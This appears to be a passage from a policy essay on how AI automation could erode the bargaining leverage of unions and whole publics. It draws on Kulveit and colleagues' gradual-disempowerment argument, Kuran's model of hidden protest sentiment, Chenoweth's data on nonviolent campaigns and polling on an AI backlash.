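Disclosure rules could give workers some of this information without a strike. Both recent union contracts already contain limited versions of such rules. The East Coast ports have to involve the dockworkers' union before they buy technology, and Hollywood studios have to notify the writers' union if they license scripts for AI training. Notice is most useful to a union before a purchase, when the employer may still need its members' help to install the new system and keep the old one running.

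Few workers have contracts like these, and think tanks have proposed wider rights. In Britain, IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* argues that ministers should make employers disclose their use of AI to employees, and consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for stronger bargaining rights through bills such as the PRO Act. It argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. Legislators would still have to adopt both proposals.

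A list of the AI systems an employer uses doesn't show how much work could continue without its staff. A hospital might report that it uses AI to schedule operations, but the schedulers would still need to know whether the system could run for a month with nobody checking it, and the hospital might not know either.

More useful disclosures would cover emergency staffing plans, the number of managers trained to do other people's jobs, stocks of finished goods and insurance against strikes. In the 1962 New York newspaper strike, every struck or locked-out paper except the Daily News had insurance that reduced its losses. But employers would strongly resist publishing such details, since a union could use them to plan a strike. An employer might also exaggerate its preparations to discourage a strike, so someone independent would have to check the disclosures.

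American unions disagree about how far to oppose AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, points out that data centres have brought construction unions a great deal of work. Construction spending on them reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, and building trades unions have fought proposals to slow construction. The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Electricians wiring data centres may have more bargaining power than ever, partly because of AI systems that could weaken the bargaining power of office workers.

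## Whether the argument extends from workers to whole publics

Dockworkers who lose their leverage at the port can still vote, and they may find other work that somebody needs done. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's leverage at work, their vote and their prospects of other work all at once. Their argument requires only that companies and governments keep replacing people wherever machines do the job better or more cheaply. It doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owners.

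### The argument step by step

The argument has six steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Argument, and past cases in which states seized property or revoked rights |
| People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought | Labour has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and historical research links states' need for taxes and soldiers to wider political rights |
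| If that need shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken | Mostly argument |
| AI would follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Argument |
| A loss of influence in one area spreads to others | Past cases, such as the tobacco industry using its money to sway both governments and the public |
| Enough of these losses together would leave people permanently unable to protect themselves | Argument |

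Most of the evidence is about the past, while the steps about AI rest mainly on reasoning, which is hard to avoid in a forecast. The second step also has a gap. Labour's steady share shows that the economy has used people's work, but it doesn't show that the economy has served people for that reason. To find out, researchers would want to compare states that need their people with similar states that don't, and there are no clear examples of the second kind. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". Their nearest comparison is with states that live on oil income, and even those need human soldiers and officials.

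A union's leverage is hard to see because the union seldom uses it. A state, by contrast, draws on its people's taxes and labour every day, and people may overlook the leverage this gives them because the state has never stopped doing it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that prosperity could hide the loss of bargaining power. People might live well on investments, benefits or a basic income while machines took over production and more of the decisions about it. A hypothetical government budget shows how this could happen.

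| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work and spending | 80 | 30 |
| Tax from AI companies and other sources | 20 | 170 |
| Benefits paid to people | 30 | 90 |
| Effect on the budget if people stop paying tax and the government stops their benefits | Loses 50 | Gains 60 |

In the second column, people pay less tax and get three times the benefits, so most of them would probably feel better off. But suppose they all stopped paying tax and the government stopped their benefits in return. The government would once have been 50 worse off, but now it would be 60 better off. The example assumes that AI companies would go on paying, and that stopping everyone's benefits wouldn't cause something worse for the government, such as riots. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that redistribution can fix one problem by making another worse. People who used to depend on wages would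 depend on the state, which would have economic leverage over them.

Prosperity can hide people's loss of bargaining power only if they share in that prosperity. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites "Engel's Pause", a period from 1790 to 1830 when real wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly. Workers then could hardly have thought they were well off. A generous government could therefore make a loss of bargaining power harder to notice than a stingy one would.

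### Why a public's leverage is harder to judge than a union's

A public's leverage comes from several sources, which may fail at different times. Kulveit and colleagues discuss three: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. A government might stop needing most people's taxes while it still needed human police, or automate its offices long before its army.

How much this matters depends on whether the sources add up or work like the canning line, where any one essential task could stop production. If a government can't survive without loyal police, the public may keep some leverage even after its taxes stop mattering. But the police would hold that leverage, and everyone else would have to hope they used it well. In 2000, officers outside the presidential palace in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who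 Quantified Democracy* (2025), some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. An automated force would not have that reason to disobey.

Nobody negotiates for a public the way a union's officers negotiate for its members. When an employer offers less than last time, the union has a clue that something has changed. A government doesn't make its people regular offers in return for their continued obedience. Elections partly substitute for such offers, because parties compete by promising things to voters. But a party's promises mainly reflect what it needs to win votes, so they reveal little about what would happen if people stopped cooperating.

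Full tests are also rare. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) counts 628 mass campaigns from 1900 to 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win independence, or about five a year worldwide. Spread evenly over 150 countries, that would be one per country about every 29 years, but some countries have had many and others none. A country may therefore have no leader on either side who remembers its last campaign.

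A public is better informed than a union in one respect, though. Employers don't publish how much of a plant they could keep running during a strike, but many governments publish where their revenue comes from and how many soldiers and police they employ. A large fall in the share of tax that comes from wages would appear in the budget. But the budget wouldn't show whether a government that taxes wages today could tax AI companies instead if it had to.

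Kulveit and colleagues propose further measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would be useful, but most of them, like Anthropic's figures on its own research, measure how much AI does rather than how much would continue if people refused to take part.

### Hidden willingness to protest

People can also underestimate their collective strength. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tries to explain why some revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran to be very secure, and he fell 16 months later. His chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after April, when his permission to stay in France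 would end.

Kuran argues that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. Hiding their views is unpleasant, but they may lose more by expressing them. Speaking out becomes less dangerous as more people join the opposition, so each person has some level of visible opposition at which doing so becomes worthwhile.

A simplified version has ten people. One of them will protest alone. Two will join if they see at least two others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others, respectively. On the first day, one person protests and nobody joins. If one of the people who needed to see two others becomes a little angrier and now needs to see only one, that person joins too. The two protesters bring in a third, who brings in a fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting.

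The average number of companions people needed had fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. An opinion poll might have missed the change even if everyone had answered honestly, and people hiding their views from the police may not. The East European revolutions of 1989 fit this pattern. By hiding their dislike of their governments, people had misled one another, and themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

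Under Kuran's model, a public that has been quiet for decades may be much stronger than anyone thinks. But the model deals with how many people would join a refusal, whereas automation changes how much the refusal would hurt. People could underestimate how many would join and overestimate how much it would hurt.

Demonstrations can correct the error that Kuran describes and, in doing so, make people overconfident. Suppose people think that 5 percent of the country would join a general strike and that each percent would cost the government 4 million a day. They expect the strike to cost it 20 million a day. In fact, 20 percent would join, but automation has cut the cost to 1 million for each percent, so their estimate happens to be right. Then a huge march reveals that 20 percent are willing to join. If nobody has noticed the automation, people will now expect a strike to cost the government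 80 million a day, four times the true figure.

### The falling success of nonviolent campaigns

Chenoweth's data are the best-known evidence on how often mass refusal works. Chenoweth counts a campaign as successful if its own efforts overthrow the government or win independence within a year of its peak. This test is so strict that India's struggle for independence counted as only a partial success because it took too long, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth found that 51 percent of completed nonviolent campaigns since 1900 had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones.

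The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. From 2010 to 2019 it was below 34 percent. In July 2025, Harvard Magazine gave the same figure for the period since 2010.

Other estimates of the success rate are lower. Chief Organizer's *Protests Aren't Movements* (2022) quotes a report that it may have fallen to one in six in the early 2020s. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the web page of Chenoweth's research group, says that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That doesn't match a success rate of about a third, so the two figures probably cover different sets of movements or treat partial successes differently. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the released dataset stops at 2019 and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page still lists no release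 date for the version that runs to 2021.

Chenoweth's 2020 article put most of the blame on changes in the campaigns:

- They had become smaller. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010.
- They relied too much on marches, which are easier to organise than general strikes but less disruptive.
- They organised through social media, which brings out crowds quickly but doesn't build organisations that can plan and negotiate. It also makes surveillance easier.
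- More than half had violent fringes, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for repression.

The article gave less weight to the idea that governments had become better at resisting. By 2025, Chenoweth seemed to give it more. Harvard Magazine reported that fewer members of the security forces were changing sides, and that this mattered even more than the reliance on marches. Governments had purged disloyal officers, trained soldiers to resist appeals from the crowd, and borrowed forces from abroad. A third explanation, in Sojourners' *Why Today’s Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*, is that protesters and governments both learn quickly from other countries, which produces short waves of success and then of failure.

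Large numbers alone may not be enough for a protest to succeed. In Bahrain, more than 3.5 percent of the population protested, a share that activists often treat as a guarantee of success, and the protesters still lost. Saudi Arabia had sent troops, so the monarchy could rely partly on soldiers who had no relatives in the crowd. BP similarly relied on contractors when it locked out its refinery workers, and neither needed AI to do this.

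Some of the fall in success rates could be statistical. Suppose 60 well-organised campaigns start in one decade and half of them succeed. In the next decade, another 60 do equally well, but social media also makes possible 36 hurried campaigns, of which only three succeed. The overall rate drops to 34 percent even though well-organised campaigns do as well as before. (The totals of 60 nonviolent campaigns begun in the 2000s and 96 in the 2010s are real, but the success rates are invented.) Chenoweth doubted a similar explanation because armed campaigns have also been failing more often while becoming rarer. But armed groups lost many of their foreign sponsors after the Cold War, which might explain their failures separately.

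The underlying data are also in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Crabtree and Holbein argue that Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) misreported some results and that its findings change under reasonable alternative methods. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026 and replied in August that the evidence was "surprisingly strong". The dispute is over whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, not over the fall since 2010.

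*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) examines a problem that could also affect the fall in the success rate. Researchers may overlook campaigns that left few records. If they missed a larger share of the failures from the 1960s than from the 2010s, the recorded success rate for the 1960s would be too high, and the real fall would be smaller than the recorded one.

AI is not the main cause in any of these explanations, and the fall in success rates began long before today's AI models existed, so it isn't evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. Still, people started far more campaigns in the decade when campaigns were succeeding less often, whereas American workers largely stopped striking as strikes stopped bringing gains. Protesters may have overestimated their chances, but they may also have had worse governments to protest against or found protests easier to start.

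### Whether the public has noticed

Americans are worried about AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay published in May 2026, describes their opinion of it as broadly negative and cites a January survey in which AI was gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue. *Betting on Humans* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) reports that polls show concern about automation's effects on people's own jobs and on the country. It adds that people want to work for a living and have little interest in a basic income. That preference would help protect their leverage, since people with jobs can withhold their labor, but they may want to work for other reasons, such as pride in what they do.

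Some of this worry has reached politics. The essay reports louder calls for a halt to new data centres, and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed their construction.

This is some evidence against the idea that people will stay passive throughout the transition. It is weaker evidence that they know how much leverage they have. Someone can dislike AI because she fears for her job, or because her nephew can't find work, and still assume that voters could stop it in ten years as easily as today. That assumption might be right, but asking people about their attitudes to AI doesn't test it.

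Opposition to data centres comes closer, because it means refusing something that AI companies need. But the essay notes an argument that this opposition has more to do with keeping construction out of the neighbourhood than with AI. Refusing also gives a town leverage only over a particular project, since the company can try another town. The public gains leverage over AI only if so many towns refuse that companies run out of good places to build.

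Pollsters don't seem to have asked people directly about their leverage. A useful question would be what would happen if a quarter of the country's workers stayed home for a month, and whether the effect would be larger or smaller in ten years. Researchers could then compare the answers with estimates from people who run power stations, hospitals and tax offices.

### Whether a backlash would come too late

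*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that by May 2026 anxiety about AI hadn't yet turned into a real backlash, meaning concrete demands for tough policies. In an April Fox News poll, at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. State bills on AI and work were modest, mostly limiting how employers could use AI to monitor staff or make decisions about them.

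The essay predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people generally blame AI. The threshold is a guess, but recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the president's party's vote share by about one point. A two-point loss would have been enough to change the result in 2024.

American unemployment has been slightly above 4 percent in recent years, so the trigger would be slightly above 6 percent. The essay cites a survey in which economists expected 6 percent unemployment in 2030 in the scenario where AI advances fastest. If they are right, the backlash might not have begun by then even in that scenario.

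Unemployment can also understate lost work, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. Suppose that of 100 people in the labour force, 96 have jobs and four are looking. Ten lose their jobs, and eight of those give up looking. Unemployment rises only from 4 percent to 6.5 percent (6 out of 92), although more than a tenth of the jobs have gone. The same economists expected a bigger change in how many people were in the labour force.

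A backlash at 6 percent unemployment could still come in time. Nearly everyone who wanted a job would have one, and those who had lost theirs could vote. The essay also describes research finding that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing, so layoffs can change the votes of many people who keep their jobs.

But job losses may come only after workers have lost bargaining power. In the example of the plant with new controls, the strike threat lost 80 percent of its force before the company dismissed anyone. Nobody knows whether this will be the more common pattern. If firms across the economy keep people on while machines become able to cover for them, a two-point rise in unemployment could come after workers have lost most of their power to stop production. If firms instead dismiss people as soon as machines can do part of their work, the backlash would come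 while the remaining workers were still essential.

The essay argues that AI companies can't simply design a new social contract and hand it to the public, because lasting settlements come from conflict between groups with real power. Its main example is the New Deal, which President Roosevelt's advisers drew up under pressure from populist movements and sit-down strikes. On this account, it matters when people organise. Sit-down strikers could stop a factory, but people who organise only after losing their jobs would have just votes and protests.

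### Votes, laws and false alarms

A critic could reply that votes and protests are enough to protect people who have no labour to withhold. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians in many democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Courts also protect people whose work nobody needs. If these protections rest on law and on widely shared beliefs about how a government should treat people, they could outlast the economic need for labour.

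Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections and laws matter, but think they would weaken as people became less necessary, because a government would lose less by ignoring its voters. Pensioners aren't a test of this claim, since they live alongside millions of workers whom the state does need, including many of their own children. Law has a similar weakness. When New York's printers gave up their power to stop the presses, they got a contract that a court could enforce against the newspapers. A public that gives up its leverage over the government has to rely on the government's own judges and officials to enforce its rights, though at present these are people who can refuse orders.

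The historical record doesn't clearly favour either side. Harvard Magazine reports that a democracy has a tiny chance of collapsing in any given year, but that once leaders start dismantling one, it usually falls. In a study of 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule. Those governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so that need was not enough to save democracy. But other studies have found that most countries where democracy broke down eventually reversed course, especially in the past 30 years. If they recovered because their rulers still depended on the population, AI could make the next collapse harder to reverse. They may instead have recovered for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or divisions among the rulers.

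Human work may also remain essential for a long time. Leicht and Ball point out that people in the early Industrial Revolution couldn't have imagined most of today's jobs, and argue that people now are probably just as bad at imagining the next ones. They think nobody can know yet whether those jobs will come, because the early stages of mass displacement would look much like the ordinary disruption of any industrial revolution. This is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of lost leverage, and also to doubt that job figures would provide a clear warning if the forecasts were right.

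Even if people keep working, that wouldn't guarantee them leverage. In Restrepo's model, people keep earning decent wages, but the economy's output would barely fall if they stopped working. The objection is much stronger if people keep some task that everything else depends on and can collectively refuse to do it.

An early alarm can do harm if it is wrong. Leicht and Ball warn against banning automation in existing jobs or making layoffs much harder, because such rules could stop firms and workers from finding better arrangements. They blame similar protections in Europe for making its firms slow to reorganise. The West Coast dockworkers made a milder mistake of this kind when they expected job losses too soon.

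Kulveit and colleagues would answer that waiting is worse, because people may be unable to recover their influence once they lose it. If so, even a modest chance of such a loss could justify considerable caution. But the claim that lost influence may be unrecoverable is one of the steps they support mainly by argument.

Some precautions would do little harm if the alarm were false. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that AI companies help build "self-activating triggers", which would start a policy automatically when some indicator crossed a set level. A legislature could pass such a rule while it still needed its voters' taxes, and the rule would do nothing until the indicator crossed that level. The share of tax revenue that comes from people's work might give an earlier warning than unemployment, which might rise too late, and tax offices could calculate that share from records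 they already keep. A later government could still repeal the rule, so the rule would help most if it took effect while voters could still punish a government for repealing it.
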